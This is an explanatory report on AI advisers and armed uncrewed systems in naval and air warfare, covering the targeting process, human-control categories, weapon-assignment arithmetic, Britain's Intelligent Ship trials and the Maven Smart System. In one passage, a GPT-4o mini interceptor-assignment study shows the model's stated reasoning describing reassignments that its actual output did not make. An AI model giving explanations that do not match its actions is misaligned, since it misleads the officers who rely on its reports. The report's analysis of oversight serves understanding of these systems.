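# AI advisers and armed uncrewed systems in navies and air forces: human oversight and accountability

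## What are AI advisers and armed uncrewed systems, and where do people decide?

Navies and air forces increasingly use software to help decide what to attack, and uncrewed aircraft and vessels to carry out the attack. The software may rank incoming threats, propose targets or draft a plan of operations. The craft range from drones that a pilot flies by radio link to machines that can pick their own targets once launched. Governments that buy these systems have promised that people will keep control over the use of force and will answer for it. To judge that promise, one has to know at which points in an attack a person makes a decision. Those points differ greatly between a bombing raid that a staff plans over several days and a warship's defense against an incoming missile.

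### Two families of system

An AI adviser is software that interprets sensor or intelligence data and then ranks, predicts or recommends, leaving the decision to a person. Military writers usually call it an AI-enabled decision support system. One adviser may sort radar contacts by the danger they pose to a ship, while another may search drone video for vehicles worth a closer look. A cognitive assistant is an adviser that works alongside one operator, pilot or command team during a task. Some advisers follow rules that engineers wrote decades ago, and others use machine learning, in which a program derives patterns from data. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats intelligence processing, target nomination and autonomous weapons as separate problems, because lumping them together causes confusion.

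An armed uncrewed system is an aircraft or vessel that has no one aboard and either carries a weapon or is itself the weapon, like a drone that dives into its target. Whether a system is uncrewed doesn't determine whether a person chooses its targets. A remote pilot may choose every target an uncrewed aircraft attacks, and a gun on a crewed warship may select targets automatically. The software most relevant to human control is the mission autonomy, which chooses tactics, rather than the autopilot, which keeps the machine in the air or afloat.

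*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) maps where each kind of system enters the process of choosing and attacking targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, a mistaken identification does harm directly, whereas an AI adviser's mistake does harm only indirectly. Someone has to act on the adviser's output first and can catch the mistake, but is less likely to do so if they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

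An AI adviser's output can become an armed uncrewed system's order. Suppose an adviser ashore compares radar tracks with shipping records and marks one vessel as a probable missile boat. An operator accepts the recommendation, and the command network sends an order to an armed drone, which flies out, finds the vessel with its own camera and attacks. A person has made one decision, based on evidence that software had already filtered. The order sent to the drone may not include how uncertain the adviser's estimate was. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, anticipates networks in which autonomy no longer lies mainly in the individual weapon. Rules that examine one weapon at a time would miss much of the autonomy in such networks.

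### A planned air strike

The kill chain is the military's term for the sequence from finding a target to checking the damage. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means confirming what has been found and exactly where it is, and "target" means choosing a weapon and obtaining approval. The Air Force uses these steps mainly for targets that turn up during the day's flying, but says planned strikes differ only in timing.

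Planning an attack on a target such as a fuel depot normally starts 72 to 96 hours ahead. Analysts study the enemy's fuel supply as a system and nominate the depot as a part worth hitting. An AI adviser that sifts imagery or suggests targets would be used at this stage. Intelligence agencies then vet the nomination by checking the evidence behind it. The targeting staff, with military lawyers available to advise, validate it by assessing whether the depot still matters to the enemy and whether an attack would comply with the law of war. Anyone involved can object, and the staff can move a site to the no-strike list.

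Planners next work out which weapon would suit the target and estimate the harm to civilians. The staff rank the depot against every other candidate target and send the list to the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in the operation. The commander can approve all or part of the list, and this is the most formal point in the process at which a person can reject a target.

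Approved targets go into the air tasking order, which assigns missions for a period of usually 24 hours. Mission planners at the squadron check the coordinates, the angle of impact and the risk of civilian harm, and can send errors back for correction. Authority to attack then passes to the weapon's operator, here the aircrew, who must follow the rules of engagement, which are the military's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. A crew that sees a convoy of buses at the depot can hold its fire. The staff can also withdraw the target at any time before the attack, because validation continues until then. Nobody can call back an ordinary guided bomb once it has left the aircraft. After the attack, intelligence staff assess the damage and advise whether to strike again.

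So people in different jobs have many chances to refuse. The process also takes a great deal of labour. An air operations centre usually has about five tasking orders in progress at once, from one at the strategy stage to one under assessment, so software that speeds up the reading and ranking is appealing.

Safeguards are weaker when a target appears too late to be included in the plan. The same staff must then find, validate and approve the target within minutes, carrying out steps in parallel. According to the Air Force, an armed drone that spots a target itself may complete the last steps before the attack without a lengthy approval process.

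### A ship under missile attack

A cruise missile flying at 600 miles per hour covers a mile in six seconds. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, which reproduces a CBS television report from February 2024, describes an American destroyer that used its last-resort gun to shoot down a cruise missile a mile away. Ships get more warning of a ballistic missile. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS Mason, told CBS that the ship could see one coming one to two minutes out, but that the captain had only 9 to 15 seconds of that time to decide.

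Machines do the finding and tracking. On American destroyers, Aegis does this work. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as a weapon system that covers everything "from detection to kill", with a radar that can follow more than 100 targets. Software also does most of the fixing. A warship's combat management system, which combines sensors, track data and weapons in one display and set of controls, compares the radar data with the missile's radio emissions and its failure to answer an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft would answer. Watchkeepers can dispute the result at this stage if something on the screen looks wrong to them.

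At the "target" step, the software matches a weapon to the threat. A US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes two ways of using one such product, the Ship Self-Defense System. The system can act as an adviser, recommending an engagement to operators, and the captain or a delegate then decides whether to give the order. In automatic mode, it controls the weapons, firing them itself and also using jamming and decoys.

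In automatic mode, an operator can stop a launch only by halting the system before it fires, and six seconds leave little time for that. After the ship fires, radar shows whether the attacking missile is still coming, and the cycle repeats if it is. People make most of the decisions before any missile is in the air, when an officer chooses the mode and the conditions under which the ship may fire by itself. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering and shipbuilding command, lists among the strengths of Aegis that its automation "minimizes operator dependency". That is a fair claim against a fast missile, but relying less on operators also means that a mistake in the settings may go unnoticed until the ship has fired.

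### Three categories of control

The American military sorts these arrangements into three categories, defined in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, should engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still detect and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, time the shot and home in on the target by itself. A "specific target group" means a particular flotilla or flight of aircraft, not a type of ship or aircraft.

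Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon system is also autonomous, because it selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed so that a person can stop it before unacceptable damage occurs.

Weapons are classified by who selects the target, but the boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. The Department of Defense counts even a missile that finds its target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. The classification then depends on the crew's tactics rather than on any feature of the missile. Just Security describes a related problem on land, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the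 swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original selection allows the drones to hunt down the tanks one by one. The same problem would arise at sea if a flotilla dispersed.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless a person stops it, which is closest to the operator-supervised category. "Out of the loop" covers autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after launch.

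The match is rough because the loop suggests someone watching throughout. A pilot who fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft is "in the loop" but may be unable to stop the missile afterwards, while a sailor "on the loop" of an automatic gun can switch it off between bursts. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, would drop the phrase for this reason. He argues that the important thing is an informed human decision before the use of force, and offers as a hard case a future uncrewed jet that a commander sends out to attack enemy bombers. When the jet finds the bombers and fires, the commander, in his view, has exercised the judgment and bears the responsibility. But "enemy bombers" is a class of target, so by the directive's definitions this jet would be autonomous. Unlike the pilot with the homing missile, the commander chose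 only a kind of aircraft and left the rest to software. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether that is enough.

A weapon can also change category during a fight. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended American warships since 1980, is normally semi-autonomous, under the direct control of an operator. When more threats come in than a person can follow, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and the gun selects and engages targets by itself. The same hardware is then an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Conversely, according to Just Security, the American firm Anduril built its Altius drones to be capable of a whole mission alone, but has an operator make the final decision on each attack. The category therefore depends on how someone is using the weapon at a given moment, and a buyer's assurance that a system is "semi-autonomous" holds only while orders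 require it to be used that way.

### What the law asks of a strike

Whatever the category, three duties in the law of war apply to an attack. Their fullest written version is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its forces accept the duties as customary law.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. A ship's captain, for example, must determine whether a contact on the screen is a missile or an airliner. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A fuel depot may be a lawful target, but attacking it may be forbidden while refugees are sheltering beside it. Precautions in attack are the practical steps that make distinction and proportionality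 possible: checking what the target is, choosing the weapon and time that will harm the fewest civilians, giving warning where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

The legal standard for a commander's decision is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. An AI adviser complicates this because part of that information is now a machine's conclusion. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, published a scenario in which a commander has ninety seconds to approve a strike that a partner country's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The article suggests that the officer ask, among other questions, whether the target is recognisably lawful on evidence independent of the AI. This is a good question because a confidence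 score of this kind is at best relevant to distinction, and cannot establish how many civilians are nearby or whether their deaths would be excessive.

People cannot hand their legal duties over to the software. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC wrote that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. They must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and they remain accountable for those determinations.

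### Oversight and accountability

That position combines oversight and accountability, which governments often promise together. Oversight is control before and during the use of force. It includes testing a weapon, limiting where and for how long it may operate, approving a target, monitoring the weapon, and calling off an attack. Accountability comes afterwards. Someone must explain what happened, others must be able to investigate, and a person or a state must bear the consequences if the attack was unlawful. HCSS (2025), a policy brief from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, traces the link between them to international law, where the idea of human control already has an implicit basis in accountability.

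Oversight and accountability can each exist without the other. Horowitz also describes a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target and that nobody can overrule after launch. Oversight ends at launch, but the person who authorised the shot stays accountable for it. Accountability without oversight puts blame on people for events they could not influence. Conversely, an operator may have a working stop button and every chance to use it, while nobody keeps a record that would let an investigator learn why the operator didn't press it. Without accountability, a person who approves each recommendation after a glance has little to fear.

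## How do AI advisers work in a warship's operations room?

A warship's crew fights from the operations room, a compartment of consoles where officers follow what is in the air and on the sea around them. The combat management system tracks a contact, identifies it and estimates the danger it poses before recommending a shot. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake can lead the system to give the officer a confident recommendation to fire.

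### From radar echo to recommended shot

A radar produces a new set of echoes with each sweep. The software predicts where each object it is already following should be by then. If a new echo lies close enough to a prediction, the software adds it to that object's track, the running record of its position, course and speed. It then merges tracks from different sensors that seem to belong to the same object. Errors in merging can make one aircraft appear as two, or swap the labels of two aircraft whose paths cross.

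The next step is identification, which traditional systems do with hand-written if-then rules. A rule might mark a contact as suspect if it is fast, outside the civil air routes and silent when challenged electronically. Each of those clues can have an innocent cause. A broken transponder, for example, could explain the silence. Wrong identifications led the crew of the USS Vincennes to shoot down an airliner in 1988 and the crew of the USS Gettysburg to shoot down one of their own navy's fighters in 2024.

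Threat evaluation then estimates what each track could do and what its operator intends. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach. One model classifies the object as a drone, fighter or missile, which indicates its range and destructive power. Another infers intent from behaviour, such as the object's path and its distance from the defended zone. Distance alone would be a poor guide, because a missile 20 miles away and heading for the ship at 600 miles per hour arrives in two minutes, while a nearer aircraft flying past may never become dangerous.

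Finally, the system assigns weapons based on which ones can reach the threat and how likely each is to destroy it. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (2007), a review of the field, already described operators and computers dividing this work.

Machine learning can replace some of the hand-written rules. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, a 2023 study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Johnson, Green and colleagues split the kill chain into 28 functions and scored how well eight techniques suited each one. Only four fairly simple techniques scored high enough for the final map: clustering, which groups similar data; association, which extracts if-then rules; and two kinds of regression, which predict a quantity or a category. Neural networks, the layered models behind most recent AI, did not. However, the scores were the team's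 own judgments, and one criterion was whether a user could understand how the technique reached its answer. They are therefore better evidence of what cautious engineers would choose than of which technique recognises missiles best.

Learning also needs examples, but Tate and Cooke point out in *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* that ships seldom repeat the same task or meet serious threats. The two, who work at Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, suggest pooling experience from sister ships, allies and even retired vessels. Britain also gathers data in field trials. One trial, involving around 200 Dstl scientists, supplied data for developing algorithms that should improve threat detection at sea, among other uses, according to the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land sea and air*.

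### The arithmetic of choosing a shot

Weapon assignment is the step that mathematicians have studied most, beginning in 1957 according to *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence*. The standard version minimises this sum:

Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the value of threat i, the damage expected if it gets through, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon j destroys it. The software chooses xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if weapon j is assigned to threat i and 0 if it isn't. The product (Π) is the chance that a threat survives every shot at it, and the sum (Σ) is the total expected damage from all the threats. Multiplying the chances assumes that shots fail independently, which is optimistic if a decoy that fools one interceptor would also fool the next.

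In an invented example, a ship has three interceptors and faces two missiles. Missile A has a value of 10 and missile B a value of 4. Each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying either missile, so a missile survives one shot with probability 0.3 and two shots with probability 0.09. Firing two at A and one at B gives the lowest expected loss, 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1.

Now suppose that A has probability P of being an airliner, and that hitting an airliner counts as a loss of 100. Two shots have a 0.91 chance of hitting A, so the expected loss from A becomes (1 − P) × 10 × 0.09 + P × 100 × 0.91. The table shows the total expected loss from A and B for each possible plan.

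| Shots at A | Shots at B | Loss if A is certainly a missile | Loss at P = 0.05 | Loss at P = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 1 | **2.1** | **6.6** | 11.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.1 | 9.6 | **9.1** |

At P = 0.05, the best plan still fires two interceptors at A, despite a one-in-twenty chance that it is a passenger airliner. At P = 0.10, the best plan holds fire on A. Almost all of the remaining loss of 9.1 is damage from A, which is still nine times as likely to be a missile as an airliner.

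A captain who objects to either plan is disputing the inputs, not the arithmetic. The main input in dispute is the figure of 100, which makes hitting an airliner ten times as bad as letting missile A through. If that figure were 200, the best plan would hold fire on A even at P = 0.05. No sensor can measure it, so someone has to choose it, possibly ashore and years before the engagement. The officer at the console may see only the resulting plan, "two at A, one at B".

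The standard formula has no term for hitting the wrong thing, because everything on its list counts as a target. If the identification step has labelled A hostile, any remaining doubt, even 5 or 10 per cent, is left out of the calculation. The formula also covers only shots, whereas a captain might prefer to send a radio warning or wait for another radar sweep. In the basic version that Pytlak and colleagues set out, every weapon must be assigned to a target, so none are left for a second wave.

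For decades, the difficulty was computing the best assignment of weapons to targets. Twenty weapons can be assigned to twenty targets in about 10²⁶ ways, and according to *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, no exact method could solve even a case of that size in 2007. Recent methods handle more than 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets. They choose among ready-made sets of weapons for each target rather than deciding on each weapon separately. They start with a few sets and add another only when it would improve the plan. Pytlak and colleagues extend this approach to attacks in which new targets keep appearing, by planning several stages ahead and replanning as the situation changes.

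Someone still has to decide what the plan should achieve, however quickly a computer can calculate it. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), which deals with defenders who fire, check the result and fire again, recommends different actions for different objectives. Choosing between shooting down all the threats quickly and protecting the most valuable ship is a commander's decision, even if a programmer has already built that choice into the software.

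A language model can also assign interceptors to targets. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, simulated ten interceptors defending three sites against ten incoming targets. At intervals, their program sent GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, a text listing distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels and the priority of each site. The model took one to two seconds to return a list matching interceptors to targets. If it repeatedly gave malformed answers, the program switched to a conventional algorithm. The interceptors stopped all ten targets, and conventional algorithms did about equally well. The test was easy, because the targets didn't manoeuvre and the program had the exact position of every object.

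Autenrieb and Ostermann count it as an advantage that nobody had to set weights for distance, speed and priority by hand, since such weights often fail when the scenario changes. This is a drawback for accountability, because an investigator can find a weight of 100 in a conventional program and ask who chose it, but a language model's trade-offs aren't written down anywhere. The model can give a reason with its answer, which they say makes it easier to interpret. Yet in their sample reply, the explanation refers to reassigning two interceptors, while the list of assignments is identical to the previous one. The sample is only an illustration and the mismatch may be a drafting slip, but an officer with seconds to decide could easily read the explanation and miss the same discrepancy.

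### Startle and Sycoiea

The Royal Navy first used AI at sea in May 2021, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time*. During Formidable Shield, a NATO missile-defence exercise off Scotland, the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster tested two AI advisers against live supersonic missiles. Startle, from the British firm Roke, monitors the air picture and alerts sailors to possible threats. Sycoiea, from the technology company CGI, evaluates the threats and recommends a weapon or other countermeasure.

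The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) credits Sycoiea with helping teams identify missiles and choose weapons faster than the most experienced operator could. Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, who used the software aboard Lancaster, said he could "even outwit the operations room". Neither announcement gives a reaction time, a false-alarm rate or a count of wrong recommendations. The crews also knew that missiles were coming, and a tool that speeds up the response to an expected missile may be of little help in telling a missile from an airliner on an ordinary day.

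Cooke and Tate (2023) explain in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* that Sycoiea's operator can accept or veto a recommended action, depending on the automation mode. An operator "in" the loop must accept the action before it goes ahead, while one "on" the loop can veto it but does not need to approve it. The difference matters most when the operator is too busy to respond.

In a case study of a Royal Navy electronic warfare system, the UK government says skilled operators are freed to supervise the system, or manage "on the loop", instead of struggling with data "in the loop". The system automates sensing and interpretation, which come before any decision to fire. But an operator who no longer handles the raw data is less likely to notice that a track is wrong.

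### The Intelligent Ship

Sycoiea later became part of Dstl's larger Intelligent Ship project, which tested what happens when many AI advisers work with one another as well as with a crew. The UK government's *£1.7 million available for Intelligent Ship* puts the cost of the first phase at £1 million and the second at £2 million. The first, which ended in 2020, produced software agents, which are programs that each handle one job. The second, which ended in March 2022, connected ten agents and Sycoiea and tested them with naval officers. Dstl aimed to improve decisions, not to show that ships could sail with smaller crews.

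Tate, Purvis and colleagues, in *The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, describe how officers and AI agents divided the work. To plan a voyage, the commanding officer worked with five agents. KNOT turned written naval orders into structured data that other agents could search. Its makers had to train a special language model because orders don't read like ordinary English. GALILEO broke the mission into tasks, and AFPO tested alternative plans, using a neural network to predict where other vessels would go. TACNAV proposed a safe route, while ACE, from Rolls-Royce, managed power and propulsion.

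In a fight, the air-warfare and principal warfare officers worked with Sycoiea, TACNAV and Red Mirror, an agent that predicted the enemy's next move. If the ship took damage, an agent called IBIS ranked the repairs and estimated how long they would take. IBIS used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

Agents with different jobs can give conflicting advice. Sycoiea might recommend turning the ship to give a weapon a clear line of fire, while TACNAV recommends holding course to avoid a collision. Another agent, CIAO, weighed such conflicts and recommended what to do. This spared the officer from reconciling the advice under pressure, but it added a layer of software between the officer and the evidence.

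The agents communicated through a test network called ISAIN. An agent requested information through the network, which passed the request to whichever agent could supply it. Engineers could therefore replace one agent without rewriting the others. They could also configure the network to hold an agent's output until a person approved it.

Dstl ran four rounds of trials in a simulated operations room. Officers serving as military advisers on Dstl's staff played the captain, warfare officers, officer of the watch and engineer. In the scenario, a hostile force was blockading a shipping route, represented by the English Channel, and the ship went ahead of a carrier group to gather information. The crew had to plan the ship's entry, deal with a submarine and enemy probes, defend against air attack and repair damage.

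In the final round, the team compared two arrangements. In one, each agent advised its own officer, and the officers passed information between the agents. In the other, the agents exchanged information directly and gave the officers the result. After each run, the officers filled in questionnaires about their workload, trust in the system and situational awareness (their grasp of what was going on around them).

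Networking the agents made the officers feel less rushed, especially during air defence and damage control, and may have reduced their mental effort. But it also seemed to lower their trust, as well as their situational awareness during the planning, transit and probe events. This may be because people who don't work through a plan themselves save time but understand it less well.

The evidence is thin, because there were only five runs and a handful of officers, who never swapped roles and had little training on the agents. Cooke and Tate call the results only "indicative". They note that the networked runs came first, so the officers may have understood more in the later runs because they had practised. But practice should also have made the later runs feel easier, so the order of the runs is unlikely to explain why the officers felt less rushed in the networked ones. The time saving is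 therefore the more believable result, and the loss of awareness needs to be tested again. Dstl didn't compare either arrangement with a present-day operations room, so the trials can't show whether either is better than what the Royal Navy already has.

Dstl also wondered whether its experienced advisers were typical, since younger sailors may be more comfortable with digital tools. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), a separate study, gives that concern little support. It asked maritime professionals about AI advice on avoiding collisions. They were lukewarm about the advice, and the older and more experienced among them did not trust it measurably less, though the data were too limited to rule out a link.

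In the first two rounds of the trials, the officers kept asking one another aloud whether the system was carrying out its tasks, because many automatic processes gave them little or no confirmation. CGI built a dashboard to show what each agent was doing, but the laboratory's servers couldn't run it alongside the agents in the final round. At a 2023 event for suppliers, officials conceded that operators needed to know more about what the autonomy was doing and why. Asked whether the first two phases had been a mess, they replied that much of the work was "designed by accident and opportunity", according to the UK government's *Intelligent Ship Phase 3* (2023).

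In one test, an agent called Blue Mirror tried to predict its own ship's next change of course, using only what an enemy could see. It was right 50 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on how precise the prediction had to be. Software that always picks the sensible route is easy to supervise, but an enemy can also predict what it will do.

For the third phase, the UK government's *The Intelligent Ship competition document* narrowed the subject to above-water warfare, with air defence at its centre. The team now designed the human roles and the software together, and set out three levels of automation: decision support, "augmenting" and full automation. The right level for a decision would depend on factors such as the time available, the risk and the complexity. Tate and Cooke add that an operator may need to take manual control in peacetime, to stay in practice and learn where the software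 fails. They also report that operators' trust and awareness suffered when the displays didn't make clear whether an agent had failed to find a plan or was still calculating. By the time the project ended in 2024, no experiment had used realistic data, with the noise and gaps of real sensors.

### Assistants that change modes

Runde, Godin and Blais (2021), at the US Naval Postgraduate School, explored the same idea of variable control in *Extending CA with AI COAs for Wargaming*. The cognitive assistant they studied would switch between automatic, advisory and monitoring modes. In automatic mode it would act by itself within set limits, in advisory mode it would propose courses of action, and in monitoring mode it would follow events and report what it detected. Their case study was the Marine Corps staff who coordinate artillery and air support, whom they watched train in California.

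They did not build an assistant, and how it should switch modes remained a research question. Their most useful argument is that, beyond some point, extra information stops improving a decision and only adds to the load on the person making it. An assistant that keeps offering unprompted insights could therefore leave an officer worse off.

Switching modes during an attack adds the risk that officers, with little attention to spare, will not notice they have gone from approving actions to watching for ones they should stop. Tate and Cooke compare this to driver-assistance systems in cars, where drivers have to be sure which tasks are theirs. They want a clear policy on how and when the level of automation may change.

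### Fleet headquarters and the ship without a link

Much of the American effort on AI advisers in 2025 and 2026 has gone into maritime operations centres, the headquarters from which fleet commanders direct ships and task forces. Staff there have more time than a crew under missile attack, but they also have far more data to assess. In U.S. Naval Forces Central Command's *Wikoff*, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, then commander of the US 5th Fleet, described how AI can compare new data with past patterns to pick out abnormal behaviour among thousands of ordinary vessels. A vessel picked out this way may be harmless, such as a fishing boat with engine trouble.

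In May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, invited companies to supply AI for these centres. MeriTalk reported that the request included confidence scores for tracks and recommendations on where to send resources. A confidence score could preserve the kind of doubt that determined the outcome in the airliner example, provided that it accurately reflects the uncertainty and is sent to the ship with the track.

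Senior officers have publicly acknowledged weaknesses in these systems. Vice Admiral Karl Thomas, the director of naval intelligence, warned in Nextgov's *Navy ops centers need AI to sift through troves of intel data* (2025) that the data must be trusted and curated, and that the Navy was still working on this. Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner said in GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge* that a top priority is reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. She wants staff to understand how the AI arrives at its recommendations, and promised that commanders will always remain part of the decision. That promise is vague, since it would cover both a commander who studies the evidence and one who approves a finished plan.

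Commander Michael Posey, a serving naval flight officer, lists bias, misinterpretation and failure to grasp context among AI's lasting weaknesses. In *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, a September 2025 open letter to the Navy's new chief, he asks for common data standards across commands and for watchstanders to learn about AI before they report for duty.

A warship's link to headquarters may be the first thing it loses in a fight, because an enemy can jam the link and transmitting can give away the ship's position. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (July 2026), Babick concludes that onboard AI must run on the ship's own hardware, and that a system which fails when the network drops "has no place at sea". (An XO, or executive officer, is a ship's second-in-command.) Babick also wants the software to show the reasons for each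 recommendation and how confident it is, so that tired sailors trust it enough to use it but keep thinking for themselves. He considers modest uses the most promising, such as spotting recurring engine faults, summarising logs and finding the right emergency procedure when a compartment floods.

Language models can already run without a connection. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, built an assistant for the Brazilian Air Force that searches tactical manuals and answers questions entirely on local hardware. Three fighter pilots rated its answers to five questions, with average scores between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. They complained mainly that it didn't always retrieve the most relevant passages. Looking things up in a manual is far easier than judging a radar contact, but it is close to the emergency help Babick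 has in mind.

Babick also asks whether losing the AI in a major battle would expose a weakness that the crew hasn't trained for. Today a crew can usually switch to manual control if a system fails or is damaged. Tate and Cooke warn that future ships may not have that option, because manual control would be too complex or expensive to provide, or because too few people would be aboard to use it.

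## How do AI advisers work in air operations centres and cockpits?

An air operations centre is the headquarters from which a commander directs the air war across a region. Its staff may have to coordinate hundreds of aircraft, but they usually have hours or days to make decisions, rather than the seconds a warship's crew has. Every day the staff use intelligence to write a new air tasking order.

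Once a target list is approved, planners need to find an aircraft with a suitable weapon for each target. They may also need a tanker to refuel it, jammers to blind the enemy's radar and a surveillance aircraft to watch the result. Anything they commit to one target is unavailable for another. In the official Air Force account *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the service's experiments with planning software, describes a bomber with several possible approach routes. Each route has its own risks and needs different support, so the number of combinations grows quickly.

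Once the day's flying begins, battle managers direct aircraft from radar consoles on the ground or aboard command aircraft, and they change the plan when a new target appears or a runway closes. AI advisers now help at every stage, from searching intelligence for targets to building missions and revising them in flight.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known adviser is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, for which Google built software in the 2010s to help analysts who had more video than they could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees objected to helping the Pentagon, and the data company Palantir took over, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Every US combatant command, a headquarters that runs American operations in a region or a field such as transport, now uses Maven. The military has also extended it to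 logistics, supply chains and budgets (Defense One, 2026).

Maven begins work on a target by detecting objects. Convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns from labelled pictures, search imagery for people, vehicles and equipment and attach a location to each one. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, the software also distinguishes between friends, enemies and civilians. That is much harder than finding a truck, because a picture shows the truck's shape but often not who is driving it or why.

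The system then combines these detections with other information. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, described Maven to Al-Monitor (2026) as essentially an overlay of sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence on enemy troops with the positions of deployed forces. A vehicle in a satellite picture might match a radio signal from the same spot and a report of a missile unit nearby. These three sources are strong evidence only if they are independent. If the report's writer relied on the same satellite picture, the staff would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

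Maven nominates targets from the fused picture and can nominate up to 1,000 an hour, according to Sandboxx. If a person needed five minutes to check each nomination, keeping up would take about 83 people working without a break. With fewer people, the staff would have to check fewer nominations or spend less time on each.

A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then suggests which weapon should attack each target. It makes the same kind of calculation as a warship's software does when assigning interceptors to missiles, and it depends just as heavily on values that somebody set beforehand. Al-Monitor describes a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed Maven turning an observed threat into a targeting workflow, weighing the available forces and giving the commander options.

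In the last step, a person approves the target. Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives and reports that the company's software can automate much of what follows by connecting the sensor that found the target to the weapon that will attack it. In trials, a soldier approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet. A direct link from approval to weapon would remove the chances that squadron planners and aircrew normally have to object.

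Approving targets inside the software helps with accountability, because the system can log who approved a target, when, and what was on the screen. Such a log would help an investigator, but it wouldn't show whether the person examined the evidence before approving the target. In March 2026 a Pentagon memo set out a plan to make Maven a program of record (a permanent programme with its own budget) by the end of September. Bloomberg (2026) reported that, according to the memo, this would allow rigorous testing standards and "clear lines of accountability for performance". Accountability for the software's performance is narrower than accountability for a strike.

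AI advisers appeal to commanders because they help forces strike more targets in the same time. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, ten times what had been possible before.

Maven also includes a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which works mainly with text. It can summarise a pile of intelligence reports, answer a typed question about which launchers have moved since yesterday, or draft a plan for the staff to edit. This mainly saves time on reading and writing. Its mistakes are harder to catch than those of computer vision, because an analyst can check a doubtful label against the picture, but to check a summary the analyst has to read the reports it was supposed to replace. Ohlund adds that language models may not have learned military jargon and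 acronyms, the same problem that led the builders of Britain's Intelligent Ship to train a special model for naval orders.

### The DASH experiments

The most detailed public figures on AI planning for air operations come from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 choices, and each of the 2025 sprints covered one small part of the process. Programmers had two weeks to write a tool while battle managers tested it in simulated battles and told them what was wrong with it. Breaking Defense reported that after the first sprint, in April 2025, officials said in a press release that the tools had doubled the number of problems crews could handle and tripled the number of valid solutions.

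| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Plans judged viable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for identified targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | One tool about 70%; no figure for people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan operations that use several services' forces | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best tool 97%; people 48% |
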